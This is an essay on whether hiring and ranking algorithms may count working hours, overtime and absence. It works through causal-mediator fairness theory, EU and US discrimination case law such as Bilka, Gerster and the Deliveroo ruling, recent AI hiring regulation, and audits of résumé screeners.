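If a man works four days a week so that he can sail on the fifth, few people would say that an employer owes him the points for a fifth day. Philosophers known as luck egalitarians generalise this intuition, holding that inequalities are unfair if they come from bad luck but not if they come from people's own choices. On this view, an employer who corrected for freely chosen hours would put other candidates at a disadvantage because of the sailor's preference.

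Elizabeth Anderson, in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), objects that this reasoning abandons people who care for dependants. A parent who cuts her hours to look after a child has made a choice in one sense, but someone has to care for the child, and the rest of society benefits from that care. Most women in the German survey who worked part-time gave personal or family obligations as their main reason.

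The survey also shows why this criterion is hard to apply to a variable. The sailor and the parent may both work 30 hours, and Yang and colleagues' CIF-Rank procedure would give hours the same label for both. Treating them differently would mean asking candidates for their reasons, which is intrusive and favors those who tell the most convincing story.

The economist John Roemer proposed a way to avoid such questions in *Equality of Opportunity* (1998). He divides people into types according to circumstances beyond their control and measures each person's effort by their rank within their type. If gender defines the types, the average difference of eight hours between women and men counts as circumstance, and only a person's rank within their gender counts as effort. Ana works two hours more than the average woman, so she would get the same credit as a man who works 42 hours.

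Treating hours as non-resolving gives this result. A theory that gives weight to people's choices can therefore lead to using recalculated hours as easily as observed ones. But rank within a group is a rough measure of effort. Ana's two extra hours might come from good health or from having parents who live nearby, and a woman with several small children might rank low among women however hard she tries.

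### Whether discrimination produced it

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018) that people have a reason not to make an earlier injustice worse by treating its effects as grounds for further harm. If a manager refuses to train women and a ranker then marks them down for lacking training, the ranking harms the same women again. Yang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to prior arrests in the COMPAS data.

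Taken literally, this criterion would disqualify almost every mediator, because discrimination may have affected a candidate's schooling, health, skills and confidence. An employer who ignored all of these would have little left to rank people by. An employer may also ask why it should make up for injustices that others committed, especially if a competitor does not. Tracing the source of a difference between groups is also difficult, as the dispute over Berkeley's departments shows.

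A narrower criterion is easier to defend. Under it, an employer should not benefit from a difference it created, for example by offering training or overtime to men first, but has a weaker duty to correct for differences created by other employers, schools or families. The employer would then have a stronger duty to correct for its own unequal training than for the unequal division of childcare, even if both reduce women's scores by the same amount.

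### What it would cost to accommodate

The criterion of accommodation compares what an employer saves by ranking candidates on full-time availability with what candidates lose. If two people could share the job with a ten-minute handover each day, the employer would be excluding people to save very little time. The criterion also takes into account that the employer can change the job, which the criterion of need tends to leave out.

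Employers often control how strongly gender affects hours. At Boston's transit authority, for example, men and women took on similar amounts of overtime when they had months of notice. Giving workers more notice might therefore achieve more than a statistical correction to candidates' scores.

However, an accommodation places a burden on somebody. If a ward excuses parents from night shifts, colleagues without children may have to work more of them, and they may have obligations of their own. The burden also varies with the size of the employer, because a hospital with 60 nurses can rearrange its shifts more easily than a clinic with four. The same mediator could then be legitimate at the clinic and illegitimate at the hospital, so a software company that sells to both could not give it the same label for all its customers.

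### Three jobs

The table applies the criteria to three cases. A hospital needs a nurse for three fixed night shifts a week. A software company wants a programmer and can measure the quality and quantity of each person's output. A transport company ranks its drivers for promotion to supervisor and gives points for past overtime. "Yes" means that the criterion supports counting hours in the score.

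| Criterion | Night shifts | Programming | Past overtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job needs it | Yes, for the three nights | No, since output is known | Doubtful |
| The person chose it | Often not | Sometimes | Partly |
| Discrimination did not produce it | Yes, unless unequal care counts | Yes, unless unequal care counts | Only if everyone had the same chance |
| Accommodation would be expensive | Yes on a small ward | No | No |

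Need and choice conflict over the night shifts. A single mother may be unable to work nights because nobody else can look after her child. If the hospital treats her availability as non-resolving, the software may credit her with nights she cannot work, and patients would have no nurse. The hospital's need is strong enough to decide the case if it cannot fill the shifts another way. But that need justifies asking only whether a candidate can work the three nights, because a nurse who wants only those nights meets it as well as one who wants 40 hours.

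In the programming job, need and choice conflict in the opposite direction. A programmer who works 30 hours because she likes having Fridays off has chosen her hours freely, so the criterion of choice would allow the company to rank her lower for them. But the company already knows what she produces, and if it also gives points for hours, a slower programmer could outrank her by taking longer over the same work. The company might reasonably ask whether candidates can attend a weekly meeting, which is a much smaller requirement than full-time work.

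This case also shows that classifying a mediator as non-resolving is not always the right remedy. Doing so removes gender's effect on hours, but candidates of the same gender still receive different scores if they want to work different hours. A man who wants to work 30 hours would still score ten points less than an equally productive man who wants 40. If the job does not need long hours, the company should give them no weight for anyone. Recalculation is appropriate when hours matter to the job but a group has been unfairly disadvantaged in being able to offer them.

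Past overtime is weak evidence that a driver can organise people and solve problems, as a supervisor must. It is still the most tempting case for an employer, because it looks like a record of effort. The drivers volunteered for it, and some may have learned from the extra shifts. But few employees in the German survey worked overtime to advance their careers. Drivers who could not take a shift at two hours' notice also had less choice about working overtime, and if managers telephoned their favourites first, the record partly reflects favouritism.

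The company can't go back and offer everyone the same overtime, but it can stop counting overtime, which costs almost nothing. If it believes that experienced drivers make better supervisors, it can test their knowledge directly. A test would also count what they learned on ordinary shifts.

### Minimum hours and extra hours

The hospital could defend asking about three nights, but not preferring candidates who work the longest hours. Similarly, in many other jobs, an employer may need someone for at least 30 hours a week without benefiting from every hour beyond that. It would then be legitimate to use hours to check whether candidates meet the minimum, but not to rank those who exceed it, so the label "resolving" would apply to a particular use of hours rather than to the variable itself.

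The table shows three ways of using hours to assess Ana, Ben and Carl, whose skill scores are 22, 15 and 19. It leaves out the deduction for women and keeps everyone's actual hours of 34, 40 and 38.

| Use of hours | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per hour, plus skill | Carl | Ana | Ben |
| Minimum of 30 hours, then skill | Ana | Carl | Ben |
| Minimum of 36 hours, then skill | Carl | Ben | Ana excluded |

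All three rankings treat hours as a resolving variable, yet Ana comes first in one, second in another and is excluded from the third. A minimum can therefore be more lenient or stricter than rewarding every hour. If women's hours were spread evenly between 24 and 40 and men's between 32 and 48, a minimum of 24 would exclude nobody. A minimum of 32 would exclude half of the women and none of the men, and a minimum of 40 would exclude all of the women and half of the men. An employer who wants to use a minimum needs evidence for the specific number.

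*Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) formalises part of this idea. It starts with a company whose managers hired 51 per cent of male applicants and 49 per cent of female applicants. Software trained on these decisions gives every man a predicted chance of being hired of 0.51 and every woman 0.49. If the company then hires everyone with a chance of at least 0.5, it hires all of the men and none of the women. The gap grows from two percentage points to 100, although the predictions were as accurate as the data allowed.

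The same thing can happen along a mediated path. In another version of the example, 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women have a PhD, the predicted chance of being hired is 70 per cent with a PhD and 10 per cent without, and gender has no direct effect. The average prediction is 46 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women, a gap of six points. With a cut-off at 50 per cent, the company hires everyone with a PhD and nobody else, so the gap grows to ten points.

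Plečko and Bareinboim distinguish three rules for such a path:

- If business necessity does not cover the path, neither the prediction nor the cut-off may carry any effect of gender along it.
- Under weak business necessity, gender may affect the prediction exactly as much as it affects the real outcome along that path, but the cut-off may not add to or subtract from this effect.
- Under strong business necessity, the prediction has to meet the same condition, but the effect of the cut-off is unrestricted.

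Weak business necessity would allow the six points in the PhD example but not the other four. The rule is hard for a ranking to meet because every shortlist has a cut-off. An employer could meet it by selecting each candidate at random, with a probability equal to their predicted chance, but few would want to do this. The employer could also adjust who gets through on either side of the cut-off.

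Both versions are stricter than the label "resolving", which does not limit how much weight a variable gets. Suppose an extra hour a week raises a worker's measured output by half a point. The eight-hour difference between men and women would then be worth four points of output, but a program that awards one point per hour would create an eight-point gap. Calling hours resolving would allow the whole gap, while even strong business necessity would require the program to halve the points it awards per hour.

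The value of the comparison depends on the outcome the employer chooses. In Plečko and Bareinboim's hiring example, the "true outcome" is whether human managers hired the person. If those managers overvalued long hours, a program that copied them would pass the test. A better standard would be measured output for the programmers and adequate staffing on each shift for the nurses.

Kilbertus and colleagues also recognise that a full analysis would judge every path to the score and not just each variable, but they call this "tedious in practice". A path is still not specific enough to separate a minimum from a reward for extra hours, because both use the same arrow:

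- gender → working hours → score

The analyst has to examine the equation that relates working hours to the score. This is easy when a person wrote the formula. A learned ranker may contain no explicit rule about hours, so the analyst would have to change a candidate's hours in small steps and see how the score changes.

### Who should decide

Kilbertus and colleagues leave the labelling of mediators to modellers and stakeholders, while Binkyte and colleagues want experts in the field to help sort mediators into explaining variables and proxies. In their example of hiring discrimination by political belief, an employer may consider a candidate's record of community service but not their home address. That seems right for an office job, but an employer who needs a technician to reach a power station within 20 minutes has a reason to ask how far away a candidate lives. The experts therefore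 need to know the particular job as well as the field.

Different people have the knowledge needed to judge each criterion. Managers know which shifts must be filled, though they may mistake habit for need. Employees know whether overtime was really voluntary and which arrangements their colleagues could accept. A software company knows how its program uses working hours but may know nothing about the ward where a nurse would work. Expertise about nursing is not enough to decide how much a hospital should sacrifice to help a single mother.

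Yang and colleagues call for "an inclusive vetting process" before anyone deploys a ranking algorithm as fair. They want formal models to help people reach agreement, not to disguise decisions already made. A company might publish the causal graph, its proposed use of working hours, and the rankings with and without them, then ask staff representatives and outside experts to comment. Unsuccessful candidates have the most to lose but would still be missing from the discussion, so an equality body or similar organisation may have to speak for them.

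A public vote would not replace this process. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found considerable disagreement even about single facts, and a majority could approve a criterion that mainly harms a minority. The survey is more useful for finding the source of a dispute. For example, two people who disagree about working hours may both think that only chosen differences should count, but have different views on how many women choose their hours, which is a question for labour research.

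The decision also has to be precise about how the program may use the mediator. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a court that has accepted mediated and spurious effects in the COMPAS risk scores as business necessities. Campaigners then find that using a cut-off to convert the scores into yes-or-no decisions changes both effects. The court did not address cut-offs, so the campaigners have to prepare a new argument for the next hearing. A company that approves "working hours" without specifying their use would leave the same kind of question unresolved.

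### The burden of proof

Often the evidence is too weak to show whether a mediator is legitimate, so the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. Yang and colleagues place that burden on anyone whose assumptions minimise fairness interventions, "for example, by designating mediators as resolving variables". This is close to the sceptic's default in Kilbertus and colleagues' paper.

The employer should have to justify calling a mediator resolving, because it chose the criterion and has the records that could support it. A rejected candidate usually lacks both the records and the formula. Employers and software companies also have an incentive to call mediators resolving, since this lets them keep more of the existing ranking. If the label needed no justification, a company could remove most of the measured discrimination by relabelling the graph.

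The opposing worry is that employers will discard real qualifications. Patients, colleagues and the people hired may suffer if a correction credits candidates with hours they cannot work.

The two possible mistakes can be weighed against each other. Let p be the probability that a use of hours is legitimate, D the harm from wrongly allowing it and Q the harm from wrongly forbidding it. Allowing it does less expected harm if

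- p > D / (D + Q)

The more harmful it would be to allow an illegitimate use, the more certain the employer must be that the use is legitimate. If wrongly allowing it is three times as harmful as wrongly forbidding it, the employer should be at least 75 per cent sure. If wrongly forbidding it is three times as harmful, 25 per cent is enough. Yang and colleagues' position makes sense where D is larger than Q, as it probably is for past overtime, but Q may be larger on a hospital ward at night.

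Their experiments provide little evidence about Q. In the COMPAS data, treating arrests as non-resolving reduced utility only slightly more than treating them as resolving. But they measured utility by the original scores rather than by how people later behaved, so the result cannot be used to tell how many real qualifications the correction discarded.

The simulated moving company gives more reasons to doubt a general presumption. Yang and colleagues consider it more reasonable to treat lifting ability as resolving there, and justify this only by saying that it should affect whether a moving company hires somebody. A brief justification can therefore be enough when a mediator is obviously connected to the job. Treating lifting ability as non-resolving also made the ranking less proportional, by a measure that compares each group's share of the places at successive points down the list. And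 treating a mediator as resolving can help a disadvantaged group, as it did in the variant where Black applicants were better at lifting.

A score can lose much more information about qualifications when gender is not on record. Suppose that women have two fewer training certificates on average because earlier employers trained them less, and that an employer accepts hours as a criterion but not this gap. With gender on record, the software can add two certificates to each woman's total and still reward a woman who has more than others. Kilbertus and colleagues show that without gender data, a linear score can avoid the unresolved effect only by dropping certificates altogether. A woman with six certificates would then get no more credit than a woman with none. Under a strict burden of proof, employers who may use gender to make corrections therefore lose less information about qualifications.

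Requiring employers to justify the specific use of a mediator, rather than its general relevance, also helps. A shift plan may be enough to justify asking nurses whether they can work three nights a week. The programmers' output is already in the score, so the company would have to show that long hours contribute something the output does not capture.

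## How the law treats part-time work and absence

Since the early 1980s, European judges have ruled on when an employer may treat people differently because of their working hours. Most of these cases concern pay, pensions and promotion, but EU law defines indirect discrimination in much the same way for recruitment, so their reasoning is a good guide to how a court would treat a program that gives candidates points for full-time availability.

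### Lower pay for shorter hours

*Jenkins v Kingsgate* (1981), a ruling by the European Court of Justice, concerned a clothing factory in Essex with 35 male and 54 female employees. Until 1975 the factory paid men and women different rates but did not distinguish between full-time and part-time work. Shortly before Britain's Equal Pay Act took effect, it gave men and women the same hourly rate for full-time work, which was 40 hours a week, and set the part-time rate 10 per cent lower. Five women and one man worked part-time, and the man had returned after retiring. Jeanette Jenkins, a machinist who worked about 30 hours a week, earned less per hour than a man who did the same work full-time.

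The company said it wanted to discourage absenteeism, keep expensive machines in use and raise productivity. The court held that a lower rate for part-time work is not sex discrimination in itself. An employer may use it to encourage full-time work if there are objective economic grounds. But the rate is unlawful if considerably fewer women than men work the required hours and only sex discrimination can explain the policy, taking into account how hard it is for women to arrange those hours.

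This left it unclear whether the employer had to intend the discrimination. The British government later argued that it did, according to *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Darmon* (1985). The British tribunal that had referred the Jenkins case took a stricter view of employers. It held in *J P Jenkins v Kingsgate (Clothing Productions) Ltd* that where part-time workers are mostly women, an employer cannot justify paying a woman less simply by the fact that she works part-time.

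### A real need, and a suitable and necessary rule

Courts still use the test from *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz*, which the European Court of Justice decided in 1986 (judgment printed in the German law journal STREIT, 1986). A saleswoman had worked for the Bilka department stores from 1961 to 1976, full-time until October 1972 and part-time after that. Bilka gave part-time workers a company pension only if they had worked full-time for at least 15 of 20 years, and she had not.

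The court held that if such a rule affects far more women than men, the employer has to show three things:

- The rule serves a real need of the business.
- It is a suitable way to meet that need.
- It is necessary for that purpose.

The German Federal Labour Court then applied the test to Bilka (judgment printed in STREIT, 1987). Bilka had argued that women received 81.3 per cent of its pensions although they made up only 72 per cent of its staff. The court instead compared the proportions of women and men who could meet the full-time condition, and found that it affected women ten times as strongly as men.

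A lower court had accepted that Bilka simply preferred full-time staff, but the Federal Labour Court ruled that an employer's preferences are irrelevant. Bilka claimed it had trouble recruiting full-time sales staff, but it had also told the courts that most of its stores had no recruitment problems. More than a fifth of its employees had always worked part-time, and department stores can use part-time workers to cover long opening hours and busy periods.

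Bilka then said its real problem was that part-time workers usually refused to work on Saturdays. Even if this was true, the pension rule was not a suitable remedy, because it still excluded people who worked part-time every Saturday. The judges also doubted that the prospect of a pension decades later would persuade many young women to change their hours. The same reasoning would count against an employer that needs Saturday cover but scores candidates on their total weekly hours.

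The saleswoman had also asked for periods when family duties kept women from working full-time to count as full-time work, which resembles treating hours as a non-resolving mediator. The European Court of Justice refused, saying that the equal pay rule did not require employers to design pensions around family responsibilities. She still won her pension rights because the German court struck out the full-time condition. Doing so did not require anyone to estimate how long she would have worked as a man.

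Some German lawyers complained that decisions like this make employers compensate for society's failings. The Federal Labour Court answered that it was only preventing employers from exploiting women's weaker position in the labour market. A duty not to exploit that position is narrower than a duty to compensate for every earlier injustice, and it fits the remedy.

### When hours stand in for experience

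The European Court of Justice's *Hellen Gerster v Freistaat Bayern* (1997) concerned an actual ranking. Bavaria kept a list of civil servants eligible for promotion, ordered by the date on which each had completed the required service. The formula for part-time work had three levels:

| Hours worked, as a share of normal hours | Credit for each year |
|---|---|
| Less than half | none |
| From half to two thirds | two thirds of a year |
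| More than two thirds | a full year |

In the Bavarian civil service, an employee rated "very good" by their manager could be promoted after three and a half years of full-time work, but needed five and a quarter years at half-time. Hellen Gerster had worked half-time in a tax office since 1987. When she applied for a vacancy in 1993, the administration rejected her, saying the post should go to somebody higher on the list. She said that women made up 87 per cent of the part-time staff in her department, and a German court found that this was typical of the civil service in Bavaria.

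Bavaria argued that part-time staff need longer to acquire the skills for a higher post. The European Court of Justice accepted that experience usually grows with service, but said it was a generalisation to assume a fixed link between the two, because how much someone learns from a given number of hours depends on the work. The German court therefore had to decide whether part-time staff learned more slowly, and whether the formula was a suitable and necessary response. If it found no link between service and experience, the formula was unlawful.

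In a causal graph, the disputed path is this:

- gender → working hours → credited service → place on the list

Bavaria defended its formula for crediting part-time work by claiming that hours affect skill. The court asked for evidence that they do so in the particular job. That evidence would still not necessarily justify the formula's sudden jumps, such as giving no credit to someone who worked 49 per cent of normal hours.

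The European Court of Justice was more lenient to employers in *B. F. Cadman v Health & Safety Executive* (2006). Mrs Cadman, a manager at the British safety regulator, earned £35,129 a year, while four men in the same pay band earned between £39,125 and £44,183. The men had worked there longer, and women at the regulator had shorter service on average. The court held that an employer may generally reward length of service without proving its value for each job, because experience usually helps people to work better. The employer has to prove that value for a particular job only if the worker presents evidence that raises "serious doubts" about it.

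The effect of this ruling depends on how much evidence is required. In *Wilson v Health and Safety Executive*, another case against the same employer, a woman accepted that experience improved performance for the first few years but objected to a pay scale that rewarded ten years of it. An employment tribunal thought five years would have been appropriate. The Court of Appeal dismissed the employer's appeal in 2009 and confirmed that an employer can be required to justify its use of length of service. A ranker can therefore give too much weight even to a legitimate mediator, and one that adds points for every year of experience could be challenged in the same way.

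### Overtime for part-time workers

A 1997 EU directive forbids employers to treat part-time workers less favourably than comparable full-time workers solely because they work part-time, unless objective grounds justify it. The rule protects both men and women.

The European Court of Justice's *KfH Kuratorium für Dialyse und Nierentransplantation* (2024) involved both this directive and the one on sex equality. Two part-time care assistants at a German dialysis provider brought the case, as Ius Laboris explains in *Double discrimination against part-time workers* (2024). A collective agreement gave staff an overtime supplement only for hours above the normal full-time week. If that week is 40 hours, a full-time worker who works 48 gets the supplement for eight hours, while someone with a 30-hour contract who works 38 gets no supplement, although both have worked eight hours more than they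 agreed to.

The employer said it wanted to discourage managers from giving part-time staff extra hours and to avoid treating full-time staff worse, according to Mondaq's *Linking an overtime allowance to the fulltime norm constitutes prohibited discrimination*. ETUC's *Joined Cases IK (C‑184/22) and CM (C‑185/22) v KfH* reports that the court rejected both reasons. The first seems to fail the suitability requirement, because the agreement made a part-time worker's extra hours cheaper than a full-time worker's. The court added that the rule could also be indirect sex discrimination if it disadvantaged a significantly higher proportion of women than men.

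The German courts found that it did. More than 90 per cent of the provider's part-time staff were women, according to the law firm FGvW. Global Workplace Insider (2025) reports that one claimant received the time credit she had asked for and 250 euros in compensation. That sum is unlikely to deter a large employer, but having to change the rule for all part-time staff may cost much more.

The 1997 directive protects people who already have an employment relationship. It could help an employee who is ranked lower for promotion because they work part-time. An outside applicant like Clara would have to rely mainly on sex discrimination law.

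### Proving discrimination in a ranking

Under EU law, a claimant must first establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. Anna Nilsson describes how this works for candidate rankings in Sweden. A 62-year-old woman who was not interviewed established a presumption of sex discrimination by showing that her CV was stronger than those of some men who were. Sex need only have contributed to a rejection, even if it was not the main reason.

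The presumption can be easy to rebut. A Swedish hospital chose two Swedish applicants over a man of Kosovo Albanian origin for a job moving patients between wards. One knew the hospital's underground corridors, knowledge the advertisement had not mentioned, and the other had a friend at the hospital who recommended him. The Labour Court accepted these explanations. Employers in Sweden do not have to choose the best candidate, as long as their reasons are not connected to a protected attribute.

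Nilsson also notes that courts assessing direct discrimination compare individual applicants and have paid little attention to average scores. An estimate that women lose three points on average would therefore support a claim by Ana but probably not decide it. If the formula had a gender column, Ana could show the deduction directly.

In a Danish pay case called Danfoss (1989), the European Court of Justice held that if nobody can tell how a pay system works and women earn less on average, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate. The same principle could apply to an employer that cannot explain the scores its learned ranker produces.

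### Pregnancy and the limits of the graph

Ms Dekker was three months pregnant when she applied to teach at a training centre for young adults. The selection committee told the board that she was the most suitable candidate, but the board refused to appoint her because its insurer would not cover the cost of her absence. In *Dekker v Stichting Vormingscentrum Voor Jong Volwassenen* (1990), the European Court of Justice ruled that this was direct discrimination, even though no man had applied. Inimõigustegiid's *Case C-177/88 Dekker* explains that only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy, and that the employer's financial loss does not justify the refusal.

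A causal graph would show the refusal as a mediated effect:

- gender → pregnancy → expected absence → refusal

If the board would also have rejected a man who expected to be away for the same months, sex would have no direct effect once absence was held constant. British judges considered this kind of comparison in *Webb v EMO Air Cargo*, where the employer had dismissed a pregnant woman, but the European Court of Justice rejected the comparison in 1994. Under that ruling, the woman's absence was not a separate fact that could be held constant while her sex changed.

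Even a legal ban on doing the work does not justify refusing to hire a pregnant woman. CMS's *Refusal to employ a pregnant woman contrary to Directive 76/207* describes the case of Ms Mahlburg, whom a German employer turned down for a permanent post because the law prohibited pregnant women from working with dangerous substances. The court again found direct discrimination. Job requirements can justify using hours as a criterion, but they were no defence here.

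Part-time work lies on a path of the same shape, but the law treats it differently because men work part-time too. In the Essex factory, the part-time group was mixed because it included one retired man, and the court discussed the lower rate of pay as a rule that might be justified. An analyst who wants a graph to reflect EU law must therefore mark pregnancy and maternity leave as mediators that can never be resolving. This is difficult if a program deducts points for any gap in a CV without a record of the reason.

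### Deliveroo's ranking of its riders

The clearest European ruling on a ranking algorithm concerns absence from work. In December 2019, three unions in Bologna sued Deliveroo's Italian company over how it let riders book work (Fondazione Marco Biagi, *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna*, 2020). The court ruled on 31 December 2020 that the system, which Deliveroo had already stopped using, was discriminatory.

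Piccininni (2022) describes the system in an article on counterfactual fairness. Each Monday, riders used an app to book sessions for the coming week. A ranking divided them into three groups, which could start booking at 11:00, 15:00 and 17:00. Sessions were limited, so the first group could take the best-paid ones. One rider testified that the first group could book up to 40 hours, while the last group was left with only one or two.

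Two scores determined a rider's group:

- **Reliability** fell when a rider booked a session and did not turn up. To count as present, riders had to be in the right area and log in within 15 minutes of the start.
- **Participation** depended on how many sessions the rider had booked at times of high demand, such as weekend evenings.

The parties disagreed about whether cancelling less than 24 hours in advance also lowered the reliability score. Deliveroo did not tell the court exactly how the algorithm worked.

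The unions objected that riders who went on strike lost points and therefore future work. Deliveroo replied that the algorithm did not take account of the reasons for an absence, and that riders who logged in kept their points even if they delivered nothing. The court rejected this defence because a striker does not turn up for work. Giving notice of a strike would not have helped, since the company could then have found replacements and defeated the strike's purpose. The same problem affected riders who could not leave home because they were ill, disabled or caring for a child.

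If a rider had an accident at work or the app failed, Deliveroo used a simulation to keep the absence from lowering the rider's scores. The court concluded that the algorithm ignored strikes and illness because Deliveroo designed it that way, not because of a technical limitation.

Piccininni represents the case with a short causal graph:

- strike or other justified absence → attendance → score

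The protected attribute here is the decision to stay away from work for a reason that Italian law recognises, rather than gender. Attendance is the mediator. If it were a resolving mediator, the algorithm would be fair, because it treated everyone with the same attendance alike. The court instead asked what a striker's score would have been if there had been no strike and their attendance had changed as a result. In Piccininni's reading, attendance was therefore a non-resolving mediator, and the ranking violated counterfactual fairness.

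Suppose reliability is the share of booked sessions a rider attends. A rider books ten sessions, misses two because of a strike and oversleeps for a third. The resolving version gives a score of 70 per cent. The non-resolving version counts the two strike sessions as attended and gives 90 per cent. The rider still loses points for oversleeping, just as Ana keeps the two hours that set her apart from the average woman.

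This counterfactual is much easier to accept than the one about Ana. A rider can show why she missed a session, and we can imagine that she had not gone on strike without imagining a different life for her. The objections to treating gender as a cause hardly apply. So the ruling is good evidence that a judge can reason counterfactually about absence, but weaker evidence that courts would recalculate a woman's working hours.

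Piccininni concludes that counterfactual fairness closely matches the court's idea of fairness, but acknowledges that this depends on one reading of the documents. The match is also incomplete because the court found indirect discrimination, which allows an employer to justify its rule, while counterfactual fairness has no exception for justified rules.

Lawyers have also debated whether discrimination law covers strikes at all. Purificato (2021), in *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm*, draws on Italian, European and international law to argue that the law covers discrimination on trade union grounds. Purificato adds that such claims may suit workers whose legal status is disputed, as delivery riders' status often is. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Workers' Rights* (2022) classifies the case as indirect collective discrimination, a term for harm to a group of riders rather than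 just one.

Attendance also affected the hours that riders could work later. A causal graph has no loops, so each week needs its own variables:

- strike in week 1 → lower score → later booking in week 2 → fewer good sessions → lower score in week 3

A rider who started booking at 17:00 would find few weekend evenings left and might lose participation points as a result. An employer that looked at her record a few months later would see that she had worked little, and could mistake the effect of the ranking for her own choice.

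### Disparate impact in the United States

American law recognised indirect discrimination a decade before Jenkins's case, in *Griggs v Duke Power Co.* (1971), which her lawyers cited. A power company in North Carolina required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. Black applicants met these requirements much less often than white applicants did, and white employees who had got such jobs before the requirements existed were doing them well. The Supreme Court held that a practice that excludes Black workers and is unrelated to job performance is unlawful, whatever the company's intentions.

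Congress wrote the rule into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Its stages resemble those in the EU, but the burden of proof differs at the last one.

| Question | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Is a group at a disadvantage? | The worker presents facts that suggest it | The worker proves that a particular practice causes it |
| Is there a good reason? | The employer proves a legitimate aim and a suitable rule | The employer proves that the practice is job-related and a business necessity |
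| Would a milder rule do? | The employer proves that the rule is necessary | The worker proves that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it |

*Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* (2023) finds that demographic parity is the most common definition of fairness in research on recruitment rankers, but it corresponds only to the first row. In the example with eight candidates, the hours rule gives women interviews at a third of the men's rate, below the four fifths that US agencies have used as a rough threshold since 1978. The employer could still win by proving that the job requires full-time work. Clara could then propose setting a minimum of 30 hours and ranking the remaining candidates by skill, but she would have to show that this served the employer's needs.

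American judges have also disagreed with European ones about pregnancy. In *General Electric v Gilbert* (1976), the Supreme Court decided that excluding pregnancy from a company's disability insurance was not sex discrimination. Congress overruled the decision two years later with the Pregnancy Discrimination Act, although the causal graph had not changed.

### Whether employers may credit missing hours

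If hours are non-resolving, the software credits Ana with eight hours because she is a woman, which could itself be illegal. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, because of race or sex. A court might decide that a ranking score is not an employment test, but an employer relying on that would be taking a considerable risk.

EU law allows some positive action in favour of an under-represented sex. In *Marschall* (1997), the European Court of Justice accepted a rule that preferred women over equally qualified men, provided that the employer also considered each man's circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to qualified women over better-qualified men. Crediting hours is somewhere between the two. Ana can work four hours less than Carl, which makes her less qualified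 only if the job needs those hours.

It is safer to change the formula for everyone, for example by replacing points for long hours with a minimum number of hours that the work requires. This follows the German court's approach to Bilka's pensions.

### The law on hiring software in late 2026

The US government has retreated from enforcing disparate impact law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints against employers, then told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. Only Congress can change the 1991 law, so workers can still sue. But an applicant who sues alone has to pay for lawyers and experts, and has no investigator to demand the employer's data.

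The best-known private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says that more than 100 employers using Workday's recruitment software rejected him. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed him to sue Workday as an agent of those employers. In May 2025, she let his age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither decision found that the software discriminates. After these decisions, though, a supplier that ranks candidates for thousands of employers could be liable for a criterion that each employer regards as the software's responsibility.

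Some states and cities have their own rules. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have independent auditors check automated hiring tools every year. The auditors compare selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, so they would report the same gap for the hours rule and the gender rule. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell people when they use it for recruitment.

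Under California's rules, in force since October 2025, using software to screen out or rank applicants by their schedule can count as discrimination based on religion, disability or a medical condition. If the software has an adverse impact, the employer must show a business necessity and let applicants request an accommodation. These requirements combine two of the criteria for a legitimate mediator, the job's needs and the cost of accommodation. State rules may not last, however, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

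The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Suppliers have to examine their training data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so that technical standards could be ready first. The ban on indirect discrimination already applies to employers that use such software.

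The EU also adopted a Platform Work Directive in 2024, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. Platforms must tell workers the main parameters their automated systems use and the weight of each, and may not process personal data to predict whether someone will exercise a right such as collective action. Under these rules, Deliveroo's riders could have demanded the information about reliability and participation that the company did not give the court. The directive covers only digital labour platforms, so it gives no such right to a job applicant whom an ordinary employer's software ranks too low for an interview.

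## Testing AI résumé screeners path by path

Rejected applicants can rarely see how a company's software scored them, but an auditor can send the software invented résumés and compare the scores. Most such audits change only the name, so they show whether the software reacts to names but not whether it gives lower scores to the shorter or interrupted careers that women more often have.

### What a name swap leaves out

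Gender can affect the score of a résumé in at least two ways:

- gender → name → score
- gender → working hours → experience → score

Changing "Clara" to "Karl" leaves the second path untested, as the label swap does. A program that ignored names but deducted a point for every month out of work would pass the test.

Auditors sometimes overlook the difference between counterfactual fairness and tests with matched résumés. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) describe a method developed largely by staff at the recruitment company ManpowerGroup. They write that counterfactual fairness "maps almost directly" onto matched-résumé tests. But by their own summary, counterfactual fairness holds fixed only what the protected attribute does not affect, while their test holds all qualifications fixed. The two match only if every qualification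 that gender affects is a resolving mediator.

A large gap in selection rates can remain after an audit has corrected for the protected attributes themselves. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, trained a simple statistical model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, and treated a positive prediction as selection. Education, weekly hours and type of employment counted as merit features. The model selected women at 8 per cent of the men's rate. Barach then reversed every decision that changed when the model received a standard sex, race and age group instead of the person's own. Women's rate rose to 45 per cent of men's, still far below four fifths, and Barach attributes the remaining gap to merit features such as education and hours. The improvement came partly from selecting fewer men, since the correction withdrew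 about 7 selections per 100 people and granted fewer than one.

### What the 2026 audits found

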